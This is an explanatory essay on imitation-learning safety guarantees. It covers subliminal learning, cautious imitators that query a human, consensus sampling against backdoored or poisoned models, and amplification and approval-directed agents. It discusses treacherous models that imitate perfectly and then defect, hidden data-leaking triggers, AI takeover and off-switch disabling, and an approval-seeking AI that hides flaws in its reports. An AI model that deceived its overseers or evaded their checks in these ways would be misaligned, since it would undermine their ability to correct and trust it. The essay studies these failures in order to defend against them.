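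They call this *subliminal learning*, and they proved that it can happen in any neural network if the teacher and student start with the same parameters. The reason is easiest to see when the student is trained to reduce its squared error. Let Δ be a small change that training has made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that converts a small parameter change into the resulting change in the network's outputs on the student's data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So unless JΔ is zero, the student's parameters move partly in the direction that the teacher's did, whatever the data are about.

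The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, though it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters. It also disappeared when the student read the number sequences in its prompt instead of training on them. These results suggest that the sequences did not contain a hidden message that any reader could find.

A person and a neural network don't share starting parameters, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a model will pick up a clerk's secret dislikes from her invoices. But many of the worked examples in current training come from other models, often earlier versions of the same one. The first premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't apply to models trained to imitate those examples, because it is about what humans have done and the demonstrator isn't human. A developer who checks every example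 and finds only correct arithmetic could still be training a model to imitate a demonstrator that aims to kill people.

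## Imitators that ask for help, and the guarantees they have

Two models of a clerk can both fit every email she has written but predict different next emails. An ordinary imitator resolves the difference itself, in effect by averaging the models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that asks the clerk instead. They proved guarantees for it that they consider unthinkable for a system that finishes training before it is used.

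They also dropped the assumption, used in earlier guarantees for imitators, that the task restarts. A driving program can learn from crashes if it gets a new car after each one, but a sales assistant that offends a client can't restart the relationship, and nobody can simulate the client well enough for the assistant to practise first.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite. Each model gives the probability of every action in every situation, and each has a starting weight. The weights add up to one. At every step, the imitator does the following:

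1. It updates the models' weights in the same way as Solomonoff induction, but only on the demonstrator's choices. Actions that the imitator chose itself don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and picks a *top set*. A model gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
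3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. The imitator uses the remainder, θ, to make a *query*, which means that the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose a clerk either pays an invoice or holds it for checking. Model A predicts that she pays 80% of the time, and model B predicts 50%. Each model starts with a weight of 0.5, and α is 0.001.

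| | Pay | Hold | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | |
| Imitator's own choice | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Final result if A is right | 74% | 26% | |

The last row includes the clerk's answers. She pays in 80% of the cases where the imitator asks her, which adds 24 percentage points to "pay" and 6 to "hold".

If she pays the first time, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B's becomes 0.25, or 62% and 38% after rescaling. Each payment multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.6, and each hold multiplies them by 0.4. Model B drops out when its share falls below 0.1%, which takes at least 15 answers. The imitator then follows A and stops asking. If α were 0.1, five payments in a row would be enough, but a run of unusual answers could more easily remove the right model.

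### Why a false model can't do much harm

In the example, the imitator holds invoices 26% of the time and the clerk 20%, a ratio of 1.3, which equals 1 + θ. As long as the true model is in the top set, the ratio can't exceed 1 + θ at any one step. Let h be the clerk's probability of some action. The imitator's own probability of taking it is the lowest that any model in the top set assigns, so it is at most h. Queries add θh, because the clerk answers them as she normally would, so the total is at most (1 + θ)h. If she would never take the action, h is zero and the total is also zero.

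This also protects against a model that predicts the clerk perfectly until message one million and then predicts that she will wire the company's money abroad. The true model gives the transfer a probability of zero, so the imitator does too. The false model only causes a disagreement, which makes the imitator ask the clerk for help, and her answer shows that the false model is wrong.

The protection works even if the false model contains an agent with its own goals that is waiting for a chance to act on them. This is why the online post announcing the paper was titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained system doesn't end up with unintended goals.

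### What the theorems promise

The argument needs the true model to stay in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. When the answers come from the true model, the inverse of its weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the inverse ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the model's weight would have to fall at least a hundredfold for it to leave the set, so the chance of losing it is at most 1%.

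A second theorem limits the queries. If we add up θ³ over the imitator's whole life, the expected total is at most

s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this total is finite, θ has to shrink towards zero. Without this result, the safety argument would be trivial, since an imitator that always asks is perfectly safe. But the limit is very loose. With two actions and the same w and α, s is about 500 billion, so the theorem allows the imitator to ask at every step for the first 500 billion steps.

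The third theorem, which they call Preserving Unlikeliness, covers bad events that the person might cause but very rarely does. It relies on the fairness assumption, under which it makes no difference who chose an action. Let p be the event's probability over t steps if the person acts throughout. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model still in the top set, is at most

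t²s / [ ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3) ]³.

The limit falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of p. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the same w and α, the limit stays above one, and so excludes nothing, until p is below about e^(−800,000), or roughly 10^(−347,000). By comparison, a particular series of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, p would have to be about e^(−8,000,000).

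The theorem is weak because the factors of 1 + θ multiply. If θ is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, a complete plan can become 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely as it was under the person. In general, the ratio for a whole sequence is at most e raised to the sum of the query probabilities along it. The proof allows a huge number of queries, and therefore a huge ratio. An operator could get a tighter bound by adding up the query probabilities while the imitator runs and stopping it when the sum reaches 10. No plan could then be more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the person, provided the true model had stayed in the top set.

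The guarantee about what the person would *never* do isn't weakened by this multiplication, since zero times anything is zero. But it depends on the true model staying in the top set, and in the example there is up to a 1% chance that it won't. To reduce that chance to one in a billion, α would have to be ten million times smaller, and the limit on queries would grow by a factor of 10²¹.

### The travel agency

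In practice, the imitator can do far better than its theorems guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an employee of a travel agency who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, and she gets these proportions right by intuition. There are therefore 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of her. Clients leave if their restaurants would be more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under their own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one meal without one.

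In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries per run, and no client ever left. Most steps contained no request, so it asked for help with about 4% of the requests. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps, when one model had nearly all the weight. That model gave a certain combination of choices for the second client a probability of 22%, but a rival model with a weight of about one in four million gave the same combination 11%. The imitator therefore used 11% and added the other 11 percentage points to its probability of querying.

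### An agent that avoids being the first to do something

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies similar caution to an agent that pursues reward. The agent keeps a weighted list of models of the world instead of models of a person. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

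A worst-case planner has little reason to explore, so the agent also has a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

Their main safety theorem is that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to make any given thing happen. The proof uses a trick that also explains why KL penalties can fail, but here it favours safety. The proof changes the true model of the world so that all reward stops forever once some event has happened, such as someone emptying the payroll account. Until then, the changed model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can lower its weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the changed model. Emptying the account then has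 a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, or even be able to recognise them. Under one corollary, titled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", the probability that the agent never takes an action its mentor would never take approaches 1 as β does. The true model has to be on the list, and a program must be able to check for the event within certain limits on time and memory.

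The required β can be extreme. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.1 and the changed one has a millionth of that. To be 99% safe, the agent can ignore only about a billionth of its beliefs. Such an agent will also treat many harmless new actions, such as paying the company's first supplier in Peru, as forbidden until the mentor does them.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and hardly ever asks for help. They also show that it can behave very differently from the mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to choose heads more often. An observer who keeps count will eventually become 99% sure that a fair coin isn't making the choices, which would rarely happen if the mentor acted alone.

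This example shows a gap in the theorem. However close β is to 1, the observer is certain to become sure, and this event has never happened before. If the theorem covers this event, the last toss before the observer becomes sure must usually be the mentor's. So the agent can help bring about something new, as long as somebody else takes the final step. For example, if a plan needs nine emails, the agent could help with the first eight and the clerk might innocently send the ninth.

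### Learning to avoid traps

Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit of infinite time. Kosoy (2019) had already proved finite bounds in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for a simpler setting with finitely many situations, actions and hypotheses.

Kosoy starts with the *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover. If one of two buttons earns a reward every day and the other ends all rewards forever, an agent that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely by itself. Most theories of reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that the agent may fall into them during training, which is unacceptable in surgery.

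In Kosoy's setting, the agent can delegate any action to an adviser. The adviser never walks into a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action, but may otherwise perform badly. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the adviser. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and for a while follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't discarded, and delegates if any of them implies that the adviser would never take that action in that situation.

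If the agent plans over a period 10,000 times as long, the limit on the number of delegations rises only tenfold, and the limit on its average loss compared with the best possible policy falls tenfold. But both limits also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a million hypotheses make them a billion times larger than one hypothesis would.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

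Cohen and colleagues suggest using the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy for the KL penalty, to keep a reward-trained system from doing anything the person *might* never do.

The proof that this works is short. While the true model is in the top set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The same is therefore true of every sequence of actions. Lower probabilities in the base policy make every ratio in the KL divergence larger, so

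KL(system‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(system‖person).

Any system within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. If she would never press a certain button, the cautious imitator assigns zero probability to pressing it, so a system within any finite number of nats of the imitator can't press it either.

There may be no policy close enough to the cautious imitator to stay within the budget. In the invoice example, the imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.7. Even an exact copy of the clerk diverges from it by 0.38 nats at each decision, and no policy that always acts can get below −ln 0.7, or 0.36. At that minimum, a budget of 10 nats would run out after 28 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system decline to act, and ideally ask for help when it does. If unfinished tasks earn nothing, the system still has a reason to act whenever the budget allows.

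Even when this works, it only makes the limit apply to the right policy. The system can still often do things that the person does very rarely. Cohen and colleagues expect such a system to be "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic, but they admit that any rule against radically inhuman behaviour may also rule out the best performance.

### What the guarantees cost

All these proofs except the one for consensus sampling, described below, assume *realizability*, meaning that the truth is on the learner's list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that this is often unrealistic. If the clerk in the example pays 65% of invoices, neither model is right, but her answers will still eventually push one of them out of the top set. The imitator will then pay either 80% or 50% of invoices and never ask her again. It could also make a transfer that the clerk would never make. If every model on the list gives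 that transfer a small probability, the models agree, so the imitator doesn't ask her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator will be safe if the closest model on the list is safe, but they haven't proved it.

Some assumption about the mentor is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that a program could learn under standard assumptions when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm asks less and less often and still does almost as well as it should. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to worlds with infinitely many situations, where the agent must transfer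 what it learns between similar ones.

Designers also have to choose α. It should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. If they reduce α in proportion to that weight, the limit on queries grows as the inverse fourth power of the weight, so halving the weight makes the limit 16 times as high. Recording the person for a while before the imitator starts acting usually helps, because the records rule out many false models and raise the true one's weight.

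The person also has to remain available, because queries can become rarer under the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that they ever stop. If a service makes a billion decisions a day and asks for help with 1% of them, it needs 10,000 people who each answer a thousand questions a day. Some decisions also can't wait for an answer. For example, a delivery cart that stops on a railway crossing to ask for help could be hit by a train.

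### How many false models are there?

The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was mostly about the number of queries. One commenter described a hard case with a thousand decisions and a thousand models, one of which is true. On one unknown decision, all 999 false models predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, one false model predicts something other than the right action, and the rest of the models predict the right one. The split is always one against 999, so the imitator has to ask for help every time. The number of queries is then the inverse of the true model's weight, which the commenter guessed was below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person.

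One of the paper's authors replied that this case is unrealistic early on, because even a paragraph of real text would contradict at least half of the false models. The imitator would therefore need few queries before the only false models left were *treacherous* ones, which could predict the person perfectly but choose a moment to predict wrongly.

Another commenter sketched a method for this stage that covers two possible actions and deterministic models. It assumes that the treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and that the true model has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts if the models that predict one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all the models agree. Otherwise it asks for help. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more. This takes roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ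 queries in total. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, that is about 1,010 queries, compared with a million in the hard case.

So the method is practical only if treacherous models don't have vastly more weight than the true one. The first commenter thought they might have. If an honest model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the treacherous one has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight, and the method needs 2¹⁰⁰ queries. The author expected honest models to be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute both what the person would do and when to betray her. The commenter answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, as when a short program generates a long one and then runs it.

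Neither could prove their view. The sceptic's example seems to show that we can't assume the ratio is small, though it doesn't show that the ratio is large for real models of people.

Another objection was that developers train one neural network, not a weighted list of models, so there is no disagreement to trigger a request for help. Some commenters suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Others replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so they may agree in exactly the cases where the imitator should ask for help. Cohen and colleagues share this worry. Where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on such a group unless there were a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

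*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a robotics method that trains several imitators on the same kind of demonstrations and penalizes a learner for going where the imitators disagree unusually strongly. But for one type of learner, the disagreement often stayed below the threshold for a penalty, so the learner received a positive signal almost everywhere.

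### Agreement between separately built models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the need for a true model. They start with k finished models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

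If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to R times, and then abstains.

In each round, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of all k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying that by the chance of accepting the answer gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the safe models. Over R rounds, the probability of any kind of bad output is therefore at most R times the safe models' average, which is a ratio bound. If two out of three models would leak a password once in a billion answers and the third would leak it every time, the algorithm with R = 10 leaks it at most once in 100 million answers.

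The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two safe models out of three share 20% of their probability, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 12% for 20 rounds. For long texts, the shared probability can be tiny even when both models are harmless, because they phrase things differently. The shared probability is likely to be higher for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

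Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third embedded an invisible, made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures for the 30 prompts tested. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy test, since the two safe sources were identical and the unsafe one gave a probability of zero to every picture except its own.

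The guarantee covers one answer at a time. With R at 3, an answer can reveal up to 2 bits of a secret, so 34 answers could in principle reveal the whole 67-bit card number. The method also fails if most of the models share a fault. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a hidden trigger that someone has planted in one model than against trick prompts that already work on many models.

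*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often, and proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the answers it has already rejected. The extra risk is small if the models usually agree. But if R is 10 and each round has a 10% chance of success, all ten rounds fail 35% of the time, and the system then returns an answer the models disagreed on. An imitator that asks for help would consult a person in those cases.

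In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) come closest to a working version of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's idea in language models. They assume that a developer buys training data for the same task from several suppliers, any of whom may have included something harmful. They train a separate copy of the model on each supplier's data. To generate each token, they take the lowest probability that any copy gives each possible token, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and sample from them. They then train a fresh model on the resulting answers, so that only one model has to run when the system is used.

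Taking the minimum of the two copies' probabilities blocks changes that an ordinary KL penalty would allow. If one copy doubles a token's probability and the other leaves it unchanged, Narang and colleagues show that using a KL penalty to stay close to both copies still raises the probability by at least 41%. Taking the minimum doesn't raise it at all before rescaling.

They tested the method on hidden preferences that pass through number sequences. Two copies both learned to end their answers with a joke, but one also picked up a preference for pandas and the other for eagles, from numbers that didn't mention animals. The final model kept the joke habit and largely lost the animal preferences. In another test, it kept its skill at classifying requests and gave less unsafe medical advice.

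However, rescaling the probabilities instead of asking for help weakens the guarantee. Suppose one copy gives 99.9% to "yes", the other gives 99.9% to "no", and both give the remaining 0.1% to the same harmful answer. The minimum is zero for "yes" and "no" and 0.1% for the harmful answer, so rescaling raises the harmful answer's probability to 100%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator would ask for help 99.9% of the time.

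## Whether the guarantee is worth wanting

Suppose someone built an imitator that provably never did anything its demonstrator wouldn't do. Christiano's second claim in *Against mimicry* was that we shouldn't want this guarantee. His example was the robot that has to stack its blocks slowly. The wider case against the guarantee has three premises:

1. It forbids good acts that no human would perform.
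2. It permits the harmful things that humans do.
3. A person with an AI's speed, copies and power might not behave as that person does now.

### A proof that nobody would have written

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as too long for any human to check. The organisations behind Lean certified it as correct the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the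 finish line", and that he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

A person who wrote 1,000 correct lines a day would need more than 46 years to write this 17-million-line proof. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, didn't think any human had come close to finding it. He expected simpler proofs to exist, so people might still have proved the theorem by a shorter route, but they would not have written this proof.

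Loosening the guarantee doesn't solve the problem, because divergence measures only how unlike a person an act is, and a wonderful act can be as unlike them as a terrible one. Suppose a mathematician working alone has an even chance of getting each new line of a proof right, and the proof needs 17 million of them. Her chance of completing it is 2 to the power of −17 million. An AI that produced the proof every time would have a reverse KL from her of at least 11.8 million nats, whereas the limits in earlier examples were 10 or 20. A limit of 11.8 million nats would also allow any disaster that she is more likely to cause than she is to finish the proof, which includes almost every disaster she has any chance of causing.

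Still, the way people checked the proof shows why the guarantee would be useful. Lean can establish that an argument is valid, but a huge file from an AI might also contain code that attacks the computer that opens it. Mint reports that the checkers therefore worked from an inert export of the proof, to avoid any such code in the original files. An exact copy of an honest mathematician wouldn't have hidden malicious code there, though it also wouldn't have found the proof.

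### Four kinds of act

We can sort acts by whether a human would do them and whether they are good.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| A human would do it | Answering a complaint politely | Stealing from a customer |
| No human would do it | Writing the 17-million-line proof | Seizing control of the world's paper industry to keep one office supplied |

A strict guarantee affects only the bottom row. It prevents the paper takeover, but it also introduces an error, because the AI never writes the proof. In the top row, the AI may still steal if the demonstrator might. The guarantee also doesn't make the AI answer complaints politely, because it only bans acts.

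How much useful behavior the guarantee rules out depends on the job. Nearly everything we want from an email assistant is something a competent person would do, so the guarantee rules out little. For an AI that searches for proofs or new medicines, most of the value may come from doing things a human wouldn't do.

The errors in the bottom row also differ in how easily we can recover from them. If a cautious AI fails to find a proof this year, someone may find it next year, but nobody can undo a takeover. This favours the guarantee even when inhuman acts would do good far more often than harm. If those acts brought $50 billion a year in benefits and a disaster would cost $50 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of disaster would cancel the whole benefit. The guarantee is worth less if other developers build the same system without the limit, because the risk then remains and only the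 cautious developer loses the benefit.

A guarantee that allows harmful human acts is harder to defend, because imitation cannot improve on them. In the Arbital post on apprenticeship learning, Christiano observed that Abbeel and Ng's method never does better than the expert and copies every quirk that its features can measure. Developers can choose better demonstrators and throw out bad demonstrations, but then they have to decide which human acts are bad, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

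### What a person might do with an AI's powers

People may behave well partly because they can't do much else. Commenters discussed this under *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes had written that at least some humans make the world better, and that an AI needn't match the average person. One commenter answered that those humans might not do good without limits on their intelligence. An AI could copy that limit, but then someone else would copy the design and remove it. Another commenter thought the limits that matter might be having one body and growing up among equals, where one's actions have lasting consequences.

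If either commenter is right, it isn't enough to choose a demonstrator with a spotless record.

Speed could change a person even without power over others. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human does a year of thinking in under nine hours. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time might alter his priorities, make him care less about the real world, or lead him to decide that he was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what a person would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, because that is close enough to ordinary life to be predictable. An imitator could use the same rule and copy only short stretches of work, but it would then be imitating someone who never thinks about anything for longer than an afternoon.

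### A guarantee against particular catastrophes

A narrower guarantee avoids some of these objections. Cohen and colleagues trust their demonstrators only to avoid the particular bad outcomes it covers. If the outcome is that an AI takes control away from people, it doesn't matter that some demonstrators cheat on their expenses. Ordinary human wrongdoing can be left to audits and courts, which already deal with it.

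But their method still limits the AI's overall difference from people, so it excludes good acts that a human wouldn't do. They acknowledge that staying close to a familiar policy "limits the upside of RL", because it gives up the policies with the highest reward. This is partly their aim, since they think keeping an AI away from near-maximal reward is a bare minimum in many settings.

A designer could instead limit only the dangerous events. For example, the AI might have to keep the probability of emptying a bank account, or of disabling its own off switch, to at most 100 times the person's. Everything else, including the proof, would be unrestricted. This would give no protection against a disaster missing from the list. A general limit on difference needs no list, so it covers disasters that nobody thought of, but it also restricts the proof.

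For the worst disasters, the list may not be hard to write. Christiano argued in Arbital's *Act based agents* that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that they wouldn't kill the user or approve of it. In a comment on Arbital, he also noted that Yudkowsky objected to this optimism about robustness. But an AI under such a limit also has to recognise which of many ordinary steps leads to a killing, which is harder than recognising the killing itself. The same problem arises with the nine emails that together hand over an account.

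Developers could also narrow the guarantee by applying it only to some kinds of work. They could optimise freely for mathematical proofs, because a proof does nothing unless someone runs the file, and Lean can check it however strange it is. A payment takes effect at once, and no program can certify that it was wise, so they could keep a payment system's behaviour close to a careful clerk's. This doesn't help with things that are both strange and powerful once people use them, such as a new drug or a new kind of engine.

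### Copying a person who has AI help

Christiano's own way to raise the ceiling was to change the demonstrator. Suppose a clerk has to answer a question that requires reading a thousand contracts. Alone, she would need months. Developers could proceed like this:

1. Train an imitator to copy what the clerk does in short tasks, such as summarising one contract.
2. Give the clerk many copies of this imitator. She splits up the question, hands out the contracts and combines the summaries.
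3. Record what she and her assistants produce together, and train a second imitator to produce it directly.
4. Give her copies of the second imitator and repeat.

Each imitator only copies its demonstrator, but the demonstrator gets more capable each time. In the same Arbital post, Christiano wrote that the result could "radically exceed human capabilities". He suspected the approach could use whatever AI abilities are available, but called this a big open question. He later explained in an online discussion that *Against mimicry* was mostly about this case, in which the AI copies a person who has help.

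The guarantee may not hold after many rounds. Suppose every imitator has a ratio bound of 1.1, meaning it makes no event more than 1.1 times as likely as its own demonstrator does. Suppose also that the clerk asks for help ten times per task. The table compares each imitator with a group of people who do all the same work without AI.

| Round | People in the group | Highest ratio for any event |
|---|---|---|
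| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 111 | about 39,000 |
| 4 | 1,111 | about 10⁴⁶ |

The ratios grow this fast because the second imitator copies ten answers that may already be slightly wrong, the third copies ten answers from the second, and so on. The ratios are upper limits, and small errors in different answers will usually not combine to cause the same disaster. But by the fourth round the bound rules out almost nothing except what the group would never do.

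Support containment still holds, since zero stays zero however often we multiply it, but it now applies to the group of 1,111 people as a whole. Each of them sees a small piece of the task, and someone asked to draft a form for adding a signatory to an account can't tell what the form is for. The group may therefore do things that none of its members would agree to.

The later imitators may also be unable to match their demonstrators. A participant in an email discussion with Christiano said that Christiano came to see this as a big problem for copying a person with help. Once the team can do more than the network being trained, the result depends on what counts as a close copy, as it did for the robot. The participant suggested that the team could hold itself back, as a teacher does with a child, and make its work harder only as fast as the network learns. He got no reply on this point.

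The Riemann proof supports the idea in an odd way. The guarantee rules out the proof if the demonstrator is Alpöge alone, and allows it if the demonstrator is Alpöge working with Claude, because that pair produced it. But Alpöge hadn't mastered all the mathematics himself, so the proof is trustworthy because of the Lean checker, not because we trust him. In fields without such a checker, an imitator of the pair would reproduce whatever the AI had slipped past the human.

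### Whether imitation can produce new science

Byrnes thinks imitation can achieve less than Christiano hoped. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that a system can learn to copy what people know without learning to copy how they learn more.

In Byrnes's main example, one program learns to play the Atari game Breakout from scratch, over a million steps, by changing the numbers inside its network. A second program, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models), watches the first improve and learns to predict its moves. Engineers then freeze the transformer's numbers and let it play. To keep imitating the first program, it would have to get better at the game as that program did, but without changing its numbers. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator using Solomonoff induction would succeed, since every learning program is among its hypotheses.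 Training a real transformer can only produce the frozen network that comes closest to imitating the first program.

He draws the same conclusion about people. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but doubts that it can imitate the change in between well enough to found a field that isn't in its training data. Longer notes wouldn't be enough. In a related discussion, he imagined people from before linear algebra arriving one after another, each with an hour to read the previous person's notes and add to them. He thinks they would never invent the subject, because getting used to its concepts takes longer than an hour.

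One reader objected that a model that can write to and read from a database does keep learning, and that Byrnes had defined learning too narrowly. Byrnes answered that storing facts is different from acquiring new ways of thinking. Another reader pointed to a method from the company Sakana that quickly turns documents into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes said this still wasn't the open-ended learning he meant. He also argued that if a system learns by repeatedly retraining itself, the learning comes from the retraining and not from imitation.

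A critic in a related discussion replied that if language models in a sealed box invent less than humans would, they are bad imitations of humans. Byrnes agrees that a perfect imitation would invent things, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his argument is about today's networks rather than imitation in general.

The Riemann proof, which came eight months after Byrnes's post, shows that systems based on language models can find new mathematics. Byrnes had warned readers that he wasn't claiming such models are dumb or can't become superintelligent. The proof doesn't settle his narrower claim, because Claude's training includes reinforcement learning and Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. When a reader raised an earlier mathematical success, Byrnes noted that the system had used Lean to check its proofs, whereas humans did mathematics for thousands of years without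 a proof checker.

If he is right, the guarantee fails where we would most like to have it, because a system that keeps founding new fields has to learn from something other than records of people. Byrnes argued that this other source amounts to a goal, and that enough learning from it would dilute the good behaviour the system had learned from human text. Another participant thought that developers could keep training the system's character as it learned, and gave this a better than 50% chance of working for systems of roughly human ability. Byrnes replied that such training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. The further a system moves from that writing, the less reason we have to expect it to keep a promise to be honest.

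### "Nothing I would disapprove of"

Many of the guarantee's drawbacks arise because it limits an AI to what a human would do. People can recognise plenty of good acts that they could never perform, so an obvious alternative is to guarantee that the AI won't do anything a human would disapprove of.

Christiano developed this idea before *Against mimicry* or at about the same time. In *Approval directed agents*, the person is again Hugh and the AI is Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once, and the imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and plenty of time.

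The two standards give different answers about the same acts. In this table the person is a clerk.

| Act | Would she do it? | Would she disapprove? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a proof that Lean has certified | No, she couldn't | No |
| Deleting the wrong folder by accident | Occasionally | Yes |
| Taking a bribe, if she is corrupt | Yes | No |
| Wiring the payroll to a stranger | No | Yes |
| Sending her a report that hides a flaw she can't spot | No | No |

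A standard based on the clerk's approval allows the proof and also rules out some of her own mistakes. It is no better than imitation if she is corrupt. It is worse when a report has a hidden flaw, because an exact copy of an honest clerk wouldn't write that report, while an AI that seeks her approval might.

Relying on Hugh's approval also limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so Christiano described the less capable of the two as setting the limit. He hoped to get around this by having Hugh rate smaller decisions. In chess, for example, Hugh could rate which lines of play to explore instead of which move to make. If each of a billion small choices gets careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

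That may fail where the overseer can't judge even the small choices. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a certain design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument from physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do. Byrnes raises the same difficulty in his post on approval. He adds that developers would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned model has to stand in for the human supervisor, and nobody knows what happens when the two disagree.

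Hugh has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes punishing recklessness much more than caution. If an unnecessary detour gets 0.999 instead of 0, Arthur takes the detour.

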